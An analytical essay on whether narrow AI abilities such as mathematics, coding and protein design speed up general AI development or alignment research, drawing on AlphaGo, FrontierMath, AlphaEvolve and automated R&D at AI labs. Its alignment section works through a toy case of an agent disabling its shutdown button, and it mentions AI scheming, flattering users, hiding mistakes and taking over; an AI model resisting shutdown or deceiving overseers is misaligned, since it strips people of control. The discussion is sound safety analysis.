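OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". It described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and said the world should know what to expect from its next products. It had presented an earlier result in the same way. Shein (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that when a model disproved a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the company attributed the success to a general-purpose reasoning model.

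A famous proof makes a good advertisement because people who cannot follow it still understand that experts had failed for decades. However, it is a poor measure of the model's ability because the result also depends on the number of agents, the choices of the staff and the earlier work of mathematicians. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", but according to OpenAI's own account, people chose easier problems, moved agents between problems and decided to share ideas among the groups. Bubeck also says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the staff probably managed the work without supplying the mathematics. Outsiders still cannot tell how much the same model would have achieved with 100 agents, or without the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

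The episode shows that news of a narrow result can change a competitor's behaviour. OpenAI committed millions of dollars of computing within days of a rumour. But there is no evidence that the rumour accelerated general AI research. OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, four days before it heard the rumour. For a week, the rumour changed how the company used the model, and the computing power used for proofs was unavailable for other experiments.

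The team presumably learned something about coordinating 10,000 agents, which would be useful for large software projects as well as mathematics. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has reused those techniques. We can also only infer the effects on investors and job applicants. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* reports the Guardian's view that the result let OpenAI present its technology in a good light after a period of alarm about its safety practices. That benefit is plausible, but it doesn't show whether anyone invested more money or took a job at OpenAI as a result.

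### How governments responded to AlphaGo

The best-known older case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go. If the match increased government spending on AI of all kinds, it did so mainly through prestige and fear of falling behind.

The match ended in Seoul on 15 March, and Lee lost four games to one. On 17 March the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years, partly through a research centre shared with companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said the country was fortunate that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

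The president's explanation is strong evidence that the match affected the announcement, but weaker evidence that it affected the amount of money. Nature reported at the time that it wasn't clear whether the funds were new or had already been allocated to AI. Officials are also unlikely to have designed a five-year programme with several large companies in two days, so some of the planning probably happened before the match. If the match only brought the programme forward by six months, it moved about 100 billion won of spending, a tenth of the announced total, to an earlier date.

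China's response was larger, but its cause is harder to establish. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and in July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the comparison between AlphaGo and Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to spend heavily on science and space.

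The plan came out two months after the match with Ke, too soon for the match to have produced it. The earlier match with Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. But the State Council had already listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before that match. Chinese leaders were also following American policy, including the White House's October 2016 reports on AI. And the authorities restricted live coverage of Ke's match, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted to use it to build public support.

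Nobody can observe a China in which AlphaGo never played, so the evidence for China consists of timing and the testimony of people close to the decision. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for officials who were already interested in it. That would have made the plan earlier or more ambitious, but it is impossible to say by how much. A system that could only play Go had attracted governments' attention, but they spent the money on AI in general.

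### FrontierMath and the value of hard problems

Companies have more direct reasons to pay for mathematics. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped to write it. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The models available at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems.

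Epoch did not tell most contributors that OpenAI was paying for the work. The public learned of it in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. A contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that people should have been told, before they agreed to take part, that their work might help advance AI capabilities. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have privileged access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

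Epoch admitted that it had made a mistake. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to most of the solutions, although Epoch was setting aside 50 problems whose solutions it would not share. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

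There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems, and the released model also differed from the December one.

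Problems can help a company to improve its models even if it never trains on them. Suppose a company is choosing between two ways of training a model and uses the problems to compare the results. A score of 25 per cent on 300 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{300}} = 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. With 50 problems the standard error would be 6.1 points. The larger collection lets the company notice much smaller improvements, and it can then apply the better training method to a general-purpose model. A promise not to train on the problems does not prevent this use.

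If a company does train on such material, a problem with a checkable answer is more useful than the problem alone, because a program can use the answer to reward the model during reinforcement learning. The mathematician who wrote the problem may have thought of it only as an exam question. The contributors' complaint was reasonable whatever OpenAI did with this collection, because they could not judge the effects of their work without knowing who would own it.

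### Start-ups that begin with mathematics

Several young companies work mainly on mathematics. Most of them describe a much broader aim, although they appear to be the clearest examples of narrow research in the private sector.

Harmonic, which the Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev founded with Tudor Achim in 2023, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence". Its system, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of 2025 investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion. Theorem proving alone seems unlikely to justify that price, and Harmonic's intended markets include software for fields such as aerospace and finance, where errors are expensive.

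Axiom Math has a similar plan. Hong, who had collected the FrontierMath contributors' complaints, founded it in 2025 and raised $64 million in its first large round. The company presented an AI mathematician as the first step towards a system that reasons more widely and improves itself, and has since promoted its methods for verifying computer code. It also recruited Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist at the University of Virginia who had helped test AI models on FrontierMath problems.

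Math Inc. focuses on translating existing mathematics into Lean. In 2025 its system, Gauss, completed a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, a challenge that Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set the year before. The company says the work took three weeks. One of its leaders, Christian Szegedy, co-founded the general-purpose AI company xAI, and Math Inc. describes its larger goal as verified superintelligence.

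These statements are partly sales talk and may exaggerate what the companies will do, because a start-up that promises to change all of reasoning can raise more money than one that promises to help number theorists. The companies' move into code is easier to believe because they can use Lean there too. There is much less evidence that they have improved general reasoning in subjects where a computer can't check the answer.

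The start-ups' effect on general AI also depends on where their staff and money would otherwise have gone. If Szegedy had stayed at xAI, he might have contributed more directly to general-purpose models. A mathematics start-up that hires people away from such work could slow general AI slightly, at least until a larger company buys the start-up or copies its methods. If it instead attracts university mathematicians and investors who would not otherwise have funded AI, it increases the total staff and money going into AI.

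### Would companies invest as much anyway?

People who favour announcing such results can reply that secrecy would be worse. Without the Navier–Stokes announcement, few people outside OpenAI would have known in September that it had a model well beyond its best public one. Governments and safety researchers need such information to prepare. OpenAI said that the new stage of progress "may require more deliberate choices about the pace".

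The benefit depends on who acts on the information. Competitors can respond within days, as OpenAI did, while a government usually needs months or years to write a law. A company could also inform the public by, for example, letting outside evaluators test the model and publish the scores along with the computing power used. That would give governments better information than a race to a famous theorem, although fewer people would notice it. When OpenAI created its mathematics advisory group in September, it specified that the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress, which limits mathematicians' influence on its speed.

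The argument that companies would invest as much anyway is stronger. They expect to earn far more from office work and programming than from theorems, and those markets would exist even if no model had ever proved a theorem. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, two years before the match with Lee. OpenAI's new model was already in training when the rumour arrived. Prestige probably affects when the largest companies attempt a problem and how they present the answer more than it affects their total spending on AI.

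Prestige may matter more to those who have not yet decided to invest. South Korea's government changed at least the timing of its programme after AlphaGo, and a start-up without a product needs a visible achievement to persuade investors. The first demonstration that AI can do something is therefore likely to attract more new money than later demonstrations of the same capability. By the autumn of 2026, most large investors and governments already knew that AI was advancing quickly, so another famous demonstration would have had less effect on them than AlphaGo had on South Korea's government.

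## Does mathematical ability help safety research more than it helps AI development?

Even if mathematics research brings general-purpose AI forward, it could reduce risk on balance by helping safety researchers more than AI developers. Some safety researchers think it does. Their argument concerns alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend:

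1. Computing power, data and experiments limit AI development more than mathematical skill does.
2. A shortage of mathematical skill holds back much of alignment theory.
3. Better AI mathematics therefore speeds up alignment more than AI development.

Developers mostly improve models by using more computers, collecting better data and making small changes to a training method that already works. Much of the mathematics they need is taught in undergraduate engineering courses. By contrast, agent foundations researchers, who study mathematically how goal-directed systems behave in general, want to prove theorems about agents that nobody has built yet.

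Proof also matters more to alignment because mistakes there may be harder to correct. A developer whose new training method fails can try another, but people might not get a second attempt at controlling an AI that can take power from them. They would therefore want to understand the AI before they switch it on.

Supporters judge other abilities in the same way. They expect skill at coding and machine-learning research to help mostly AI developers. Predicting protein shapes or playing video games directly helps neither safety research nor AI development, but it can bring AI companies money and attention, which they can use to develop general-purpose models. Mathematics brings them money and attention too, so its benefit to alignment has to outweigh that effect.

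The argument also holds only if somebody uses the mathematical ability for alignment and alignment problems fit into existing mathematics. The second condition matters because AI models have so far proved theorems within established fields rather than founding new ones. Supporters think existing tools such as statistics, probability theory and logic are probably enough.

### How much faster would each kind of research go?

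A formula called Amdahl's law gives a rough answer. If mathematics takes up a fraction f of the time in a research programme, and AI makes that part k times as fast, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Suppose AI makes mathematics ten times as fast. A safety theory group that spends half its time on mathematics would then work 1.82 times as fast, while AI developers who spend 5 per cent of their time on it would work only 1.05 times as fast. If dangerous AI had been five years away, it would arrive about 2.7 months sooner, but in the time left the safety group would do 8.7 years' worth of work at its old pace.

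These figures are invented, but they illustrate who would gain or lose. Safety work that uses no mathematics, such as negotiating a treaty, would lose 2.7 months. Alignment research as a whole might not gain much either. If theory makes up a tenth of it and mathematics takes half of the theorists' time, f is 5 per cent, the same as for the developers. The argument is therefore strongest for a few theoretical programmes, and its importance depends on how much they contribute to safety.

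### Does AI development really need so little mathematics?

The history of deep learning mostly supports this premise, since theory has seldom led to large improvements in practice. One exception is muP (maximal update parametrization), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their colleagues developed to choose the settings for training large models. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying several rates on the large model is very expensive.

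Each unit in a neural network adds up n inputs, after multiplying each by an adjustable weight. With Adam, a common training algorithm, one step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. The changes tend to push the unit's output in the same direction, so they add up to about

$$\Delta \approx \eta \, n \, \bar{x},$$

where x̄ is the typical size of an input. If a developer makes the network 16 times as wide and leaves η alone, each step has about 16 times the effect, and training may become unstable. To keep the effect the same, the developer has to divide η by 16. A rate of 0.01 that worked at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. The full method has different rules for some layers.

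Yang and Hu's team found good training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Their model outperformed the published results for that version, and the search for settings took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training itself.

Mathematical ability can also help AI development, which weakens the argument that it helps safety research more. Mathematics can save computing power, so a company short of it may have a good use for an AI mathematician. With a full theory of how neural networks learn, alignment researchers could probably predict what aims a model will acquire in training, but developers could probably also design better training. Supporters of the argument accept this help to developers as an unavoidable drawback of understanding the systems.

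Past theory is also a limited guide because human mathematicians developed it slowly. A company that could run thousands of AI mathematicians on the theory of training might find more methods like muP. It would have more money for this work, and earlier access to the best models, than most alignment groups.

### Does alignment need more mathematics?

A small example from agent foundations shows where mathematics helps. Suppose an AI agent gets 100 points for finishing its task, and there is a 5 per cent chance that people will press a button that stops it. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 95 points. If it spends one point to disable the button, it gets 99, so it disables the button. One proposed remedy is to give the agent 100 points whenever people press the button. Its expected score if it leaves the button alone is then

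$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 100 = 100,$$

which is better than 99.

An AI mathematician could easily prove a general version of this result. But researchers studying such schemes in 2015 noticed that the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button broke by accident, the agent would still expect 100 points, so it would not spend even one point on repairs. The proof is correct, but the scheme makes the agent indifferent to whether people can stop it, when people want it to care.

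Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this kind of difficulty is the main bottleneck in alignment research. Researchers have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones matter. AI can suggest formal versions of a concern, but people still have to judge whether a version captures it. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If Africa is right about the bottleneck, f is small even for alignment theory, because researchers spend most of their time on work other than proofs. Some theorists go further and say that there are hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solution would make advanced AI much safer.

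Fast proofs could still help people choose better definitions. In the button example, a researcher could propose ten scoring schemes and have a model look for a flaw in each in one afternoon. This would help most with questions that are already close to mathematics, such as how to divide a neural network into parts with understandable functions. It would help less with whether different moral views would converge after long reflection, because nobody has a satisfactory formal version of that question.

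There is little direct evidence so far that AI mathematics is advancing alignment theory. One example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post in the feed of LessWrong.ru (2026). Its author wrote it in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and reports "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics.

The post treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game. It adapts the standard one-shot deviation principle, which says that, under common conditions, a plan is optimal if nobody can gain by changing one action and then returning to the plan. The adapted version describes people who get stuck in bad patterns with their future selves, even though they discount the future consistently. For example, somebody might skip exercise today because they expect to skip it tomorrow, though they would be better off exercising on both days.

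The project built on the author's earlier model of self-sabotage, so a person seems to have supplied the central idea and AI helped work out its consequences, which fits Africa's account. But the project is far from providing a method for making an AI system safe, and one post is not enough to show that alignment theory as a whole has sped up.

Some supporters see a chance to change this soon. They expect AI to be close to superhuman at well-specified mathematical problems by early 2027, and they cite a forecast with a median of December 2028 for AI that is superhuman at AI research. If both dates are right, safety researchers will have nearly two years when AI can easily produce proofs for them but can't yet take over its own development. To make use of these proofs, they would need precise problems and organisations that can use large amounts of computing power well, and they have few of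 either.

### Alignment research that does not need theorems

Much alignment research consists of experiments rather than proofs, and companies have begun to automate it. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a post on using language models to expand research on scalable oversight (listed in Fred Talks, 2026). Scalable oversight means supervising an AI on work that the supervisor can't fully check.

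Researchers can study a simple version of this problem by letting a weak model supervise a strong one. In a method that OpenAI introduced in 2023, the weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The researchers then measure how much of the strong model's ability survives:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

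PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", and each A is an accuracy. For example, a weak model might score 60 per cent, and a strong model might score 90 per cent when trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

Once a safety problem has a score like this, an AI agent can try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score. This work requires programming and machine-learning skill rather than new theorems, and the same skills help developers build more capable models. A method that lets a model learn more from unreliable labels could also improve a commercial product. This automated research may well help safety, but it doesn't support the claim that mathematics helps alignment in particular.

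Automation also works less well when progress towards the goal can't be scored. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that AI agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check, but that their judgement was much worse than that of human experts. An agent might raise PGR to nearly 1 without noticing that the result depends on the strong model being honest, so somebody still has to judge whether the experiment resembles the real danger.

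### Speeding up other skills for safety

If judgement is the bottleneck, AI developers could try to improve that instead. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes the general case for speeding up helpful AI capabilities relative to risky ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, gives a more detailed version.

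Greenblatt and Stastny consider a future in which people hand nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. They favour doing this as soon as the systems are good enough, because they expect weaker systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, which means pretending to share people's aims while working against them. To be good enough, the systems need sound judgement where feedback is poor and skill at messy conceptual research. If developers improve those skills early, people can hand over the work to an otherwise less dangerous system, which would also have more time to solve safety problems before more powerful AI arrives.

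They include mathematics as a possible target for narrow improvement. An AI that is very good at proofs and a few branches of mathematics might help some safety programmes, and making a system extremely good at one narrow skill might speed up the work without adding as much risk as a general improvement. But they warn that another skill would usually soon become the bottleneck.

However, Greenblatt and Stastny want to concentrate on skills that AI companies would otherwise neglect. Companies already compete fiercely at mathematics, so mathematics is a low priority by this standard. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and they would much prefer more time to a hurried handover. They also mostly assume that developers have separately prevented scheming, which is a large part of the difficulty.

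Wei Dai, in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, proposes making AI better at strategy instead. Such an AI might realise that building more powerful AI is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai had earlier hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier to train because its aims are clearer and it builds on simpler kinds of planning. He warns that a misaligned AI could use the same skill to take over. One commenter expects strategic skill to improve along with general ability, and thinks deliberate work should go into making AI advice trustworthy and easy to verify.

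Cooper and colleagues, a team from Redwood Research and Anthropic, have tried to measure the skill such plans need. They call it conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions with little evidence and no practical way to check the answer. Their index combines three tests:

- LMCA, which counts for 60 per cent, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Models rate the arguments, and Epoch AI reports the correlation between their ratings and those of experts.
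- ACCoRD, which counts for 20 per cent, tests consistency. For example, a model should never consider "A and B" more probable than A alone.
- DTBench, which also counts for 20 per cent, asks multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour or the model meets copies of itself.

Experts' ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible model would score about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

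Scores on this index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The trend follows each company's most capable general model at the time of release, so conceptual reasoning has improved along with general ability. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests and not on this one, so a targeted effort might improve conceptual reasoning separately from general ability to some extent.

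The project grew out of research on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating, by predicting one another's reasoning. In an update to its funding proposal, Manifund's *Acausal safety*, the team said it believed conceptual research helps safety more than it helps capabilities. The team has still mostly asserted this, though Cooper wrote when the index came out that they planned to argue for it properly in later posts.

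### Objections, and which of them apply to mathematics

Critics of these plans reply that poor judgement holds back AI development as well as alignment. A company that wants AI to run its research also needs a system that can choose good experiments and reason well when there is no known answer. Better conceptual reasoning would then speed up both. This objection is weaker against mathematics, because most AI development doesn't depend on difficult proofs, although muP shows that there is some overlap.

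Critics also point out that training techniques developed for one skill are usually applied to others, and give step-by-step prompting as an example. This objection applies fully to mathematics because developers can reuse a training method even if they have little use for the theorems, as the spread of GRPO shows.

Any general speedup in AI development also leaves less time for safety plans that need a certain number of years. In a simple model, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 shared person-years but brings dangerous AI two years closer still causes failure, because the slow pieces can't be finished in 24 years.

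AI mathematics could change that result if it shortened the slow pieces themselves. If mathematics took up a fifth of each piece and AI made it ten times as fast, each would take 20.5 years instead of 25, which would more than make up for the two lost years. The conclusion depends on guesses about how alignment research will go. According to a comment on *A note about differential technological development*, such arguments are so uncertain that they can support any conclusion, and researchers will naturally prefer the one that favours their own work.

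A model that is good enough to do alignment research may still flatter its users, hide its mistakes or pursue its own aims. Critics therefore think that making models trustworthy is more urgent than making them better at research. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because Lean can check the proofs. But people would still have to judge whether the definitions describe a real AI system, and whether the model has steered them towards an unimportant question.

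Supporters sometimes reply that a small safety group can't accelerate AI much when companies are already spending billions. Critics find this hard to reconcile with the claim that the same group could easily improve conceptual reasoning. The reply is more convincing for mathematics, but it also weakens the case for the research. If companies will build excellent AI mathematicians anyway, an outside group adds little risk or benefit by helping them. It could probably do more for alignment by preparing problems for those models to solve.

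Critics have said they would change their minds if they saw examples of a technique that improved a narrow ability in language models and had no wider use. GRPO and step-by-step prompting clearly have wider uses, and AlphaFold doesn't count because it isn't a language model. A library of Lean definitions for decision theory would be a better candidate, because it would let existing models work on questions that alignment theorists care about without introducing a new training technique. A company could still train a model on proofs that use the library, and the results of Goudarzi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning methods in those proofs would carry over to other topics. But a small library would add little to the training material that companies already have.

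## Which narrow capabilities speed up AI development or do harm directly?

Narrow AI abilities differ in how much they help developers build the next AI systems faster and in how much direct danger they pose. Programming ability affects AI development directly, because AI systems are software and their developers spend much of the day writing code. Mathematical ability affects it mostly indirectly, through new training methods, publicity and occasionally a useful theorem. Some abilities could help a person cause serious harm without bringing general-purpose AI any closer.

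A narrow capability can speed up AI development a lot but pose little direct risk, or the reverse. Protein design, for example, gives AI developers almost no help, but it worries specialists in biological weapons.

### How much of their own work AI companies have automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines that company records can attribute to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth. By September, Claude's share of contributions had passed 90 per cent, according to the stock-market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

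The amount of code per engineer has grown even faster. A typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter average at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not be comparable, because a few people who run many agents can raise the average without changing what a typical engineer does. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If Claude writes 400 lines for a job that a person would do in 100, the amount of code quadruples but no extra work gets done.

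Anthropic uses a scale developed by Epoch AI to rate AI's role in its research and coding. At AL0, people work without AI, and at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

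OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, though agent time does not measure useful output. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

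Anthropic's own tests also suggest that models are better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. In one test, each new model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

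### Has AI development sped up by as much?

AI progress has sped up far less than the volume of code has grown. METR, an evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

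METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Amdahl's law shows how 45 times as much code could produce only twice the progress. Suppose coding used to take half of a developer's time, and AI makes it 45 times as fast. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

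$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/45} = 1.96.$$

If coding took half of the time spent on AI research, a figure invented for illustration, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. OpenAI names computing power as one limit on research, and at Anthropic code review has become another. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal Anthropic study, says that in some teams reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

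Estimates of how much AI speeds up one person vary widely too. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a median estimate of a twofold speedup in coding. It treats an earlier METR result of a 1.04 to 1.2 times speedup as close to a lower bound, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join that study.

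METR's figure for Anthropic as a whole is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index measures easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*).

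The choice of index matters particularly for comparing mathematics with coding. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch's. If Todd is right, some of the acceleration METR found may be specific to coding. That would make it weaker evidence of faster progress in general, but Todd considers coding more important than mathematics for starting a feedback loop.

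AI progress can also accelerate without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers trained those models with reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and code, so narrow training material may have contributed to the speedup well before agents did much research.

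METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle these questions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason assumes that Anthropic's ways of automating research would spread to competitors as easily as GRPO did.

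### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early example of feedback whose size the company reported. It searches for better programs by repeatedly changing existing ones. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each new version and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

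1. It selects a promising program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other good attempts and their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the marked code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system adds successful programs to the database. It keeps a variety of them, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one idea.

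The language models stay fixed during the search, so progress comes from better examples in the prompts and from the evaluator, which filters out bad ideas using little compute.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine with idle processors but no free memory cannot take another job, so the processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job by their free processing power and memory. Google DeepMind says the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

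AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made one key piece of code 23 per cent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. If that code took a share f of training time, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01,$$

so f is about 5 per cent. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. On a 90-day training run, the actual improvement saves less than a day. Google DeepMind itself called such gains moderate and said each round of feedback took months. The company also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the engineers' work on this kind of code from weeks to days, and a saving like that could matter more if it applies to many pieces of code.

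Google DeepMind tried the same system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. A user can switch the system from geometry to data centres mainly by writing a different evaluator. So even if a team built such a system purely for mathematics, an AI company could use it to train models more cheaply.

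### Why companies may automate AI research first

The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that any company serious about winning the AI race will try to automate AI research before other work. A better AI lawyer earns money, but a better AI researcher also helps build better AI researchers and lawyers. Until the gains from automating research begin to shrink, other abilities are worth pursuing only to earn money or attract investors and staff. The essay predicts that AI research will become automated fairly steadily, while teachers and novelists will see little change for longer and then a sudden jump in automation.

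Anthropic gives investors much the same reason for its spending. It says in its filing that the computing power it uses internally "compounds these gains", because each version of Claude helps to build the next. OpenAI's spending on Navier–Stokes fits the essay's exception for work that attracts investors and staff, though OpenAI did not give that reason.

But the early success of coding agents is weak evidence for the argument, because a company that cared only about next year's revenue might also have chosen to build them. Programmers are expensive, they adopt new tools quickly, and tests can check much of their work automatically.

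If the argument is right, an outside coding project, like one in mathematics, may add little to what the largest companies are already doing. The essay similarly argues that someone would probably find any easy way to speed up AI researchers.

Automated AI research can also include safety research. In a sample week in July, safety research used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research. These figures may be low because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They don't show whether safety is keeping up with capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than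 safety, because existing data consist mainly of benchmarks that may not reflect this.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised systems that propose new proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. Scientists use them to look for drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes. A design tool can start from a desired function and suggest a protein that might perform it, whereas AlphaFold starts from a given protein.

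Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would need only a powerful biological model, not general AI, to develop a new weapon. The expertise matters because a design tool produces a sequence, and the user must still know what to ask for, judge whether the result is plausible, make it in a laboratory and test it. The piece is an opinion article, so its claim is an argument rather than a measurement of risk.

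Jonas Sandbrink, who led the work on differential technology development, compared general-purpose language models with narrow biological design tools in a 2023 paper on biological misuse. He argued that large language models mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, because they explain existing knowledge to people with less training. He argued that design tools mainly increase the harm a capable group could cause, because they might help it make something worse than anything in nature. The two risks could combine if a general-purpose model learned to operate design tools for users who couldn't do so alone.

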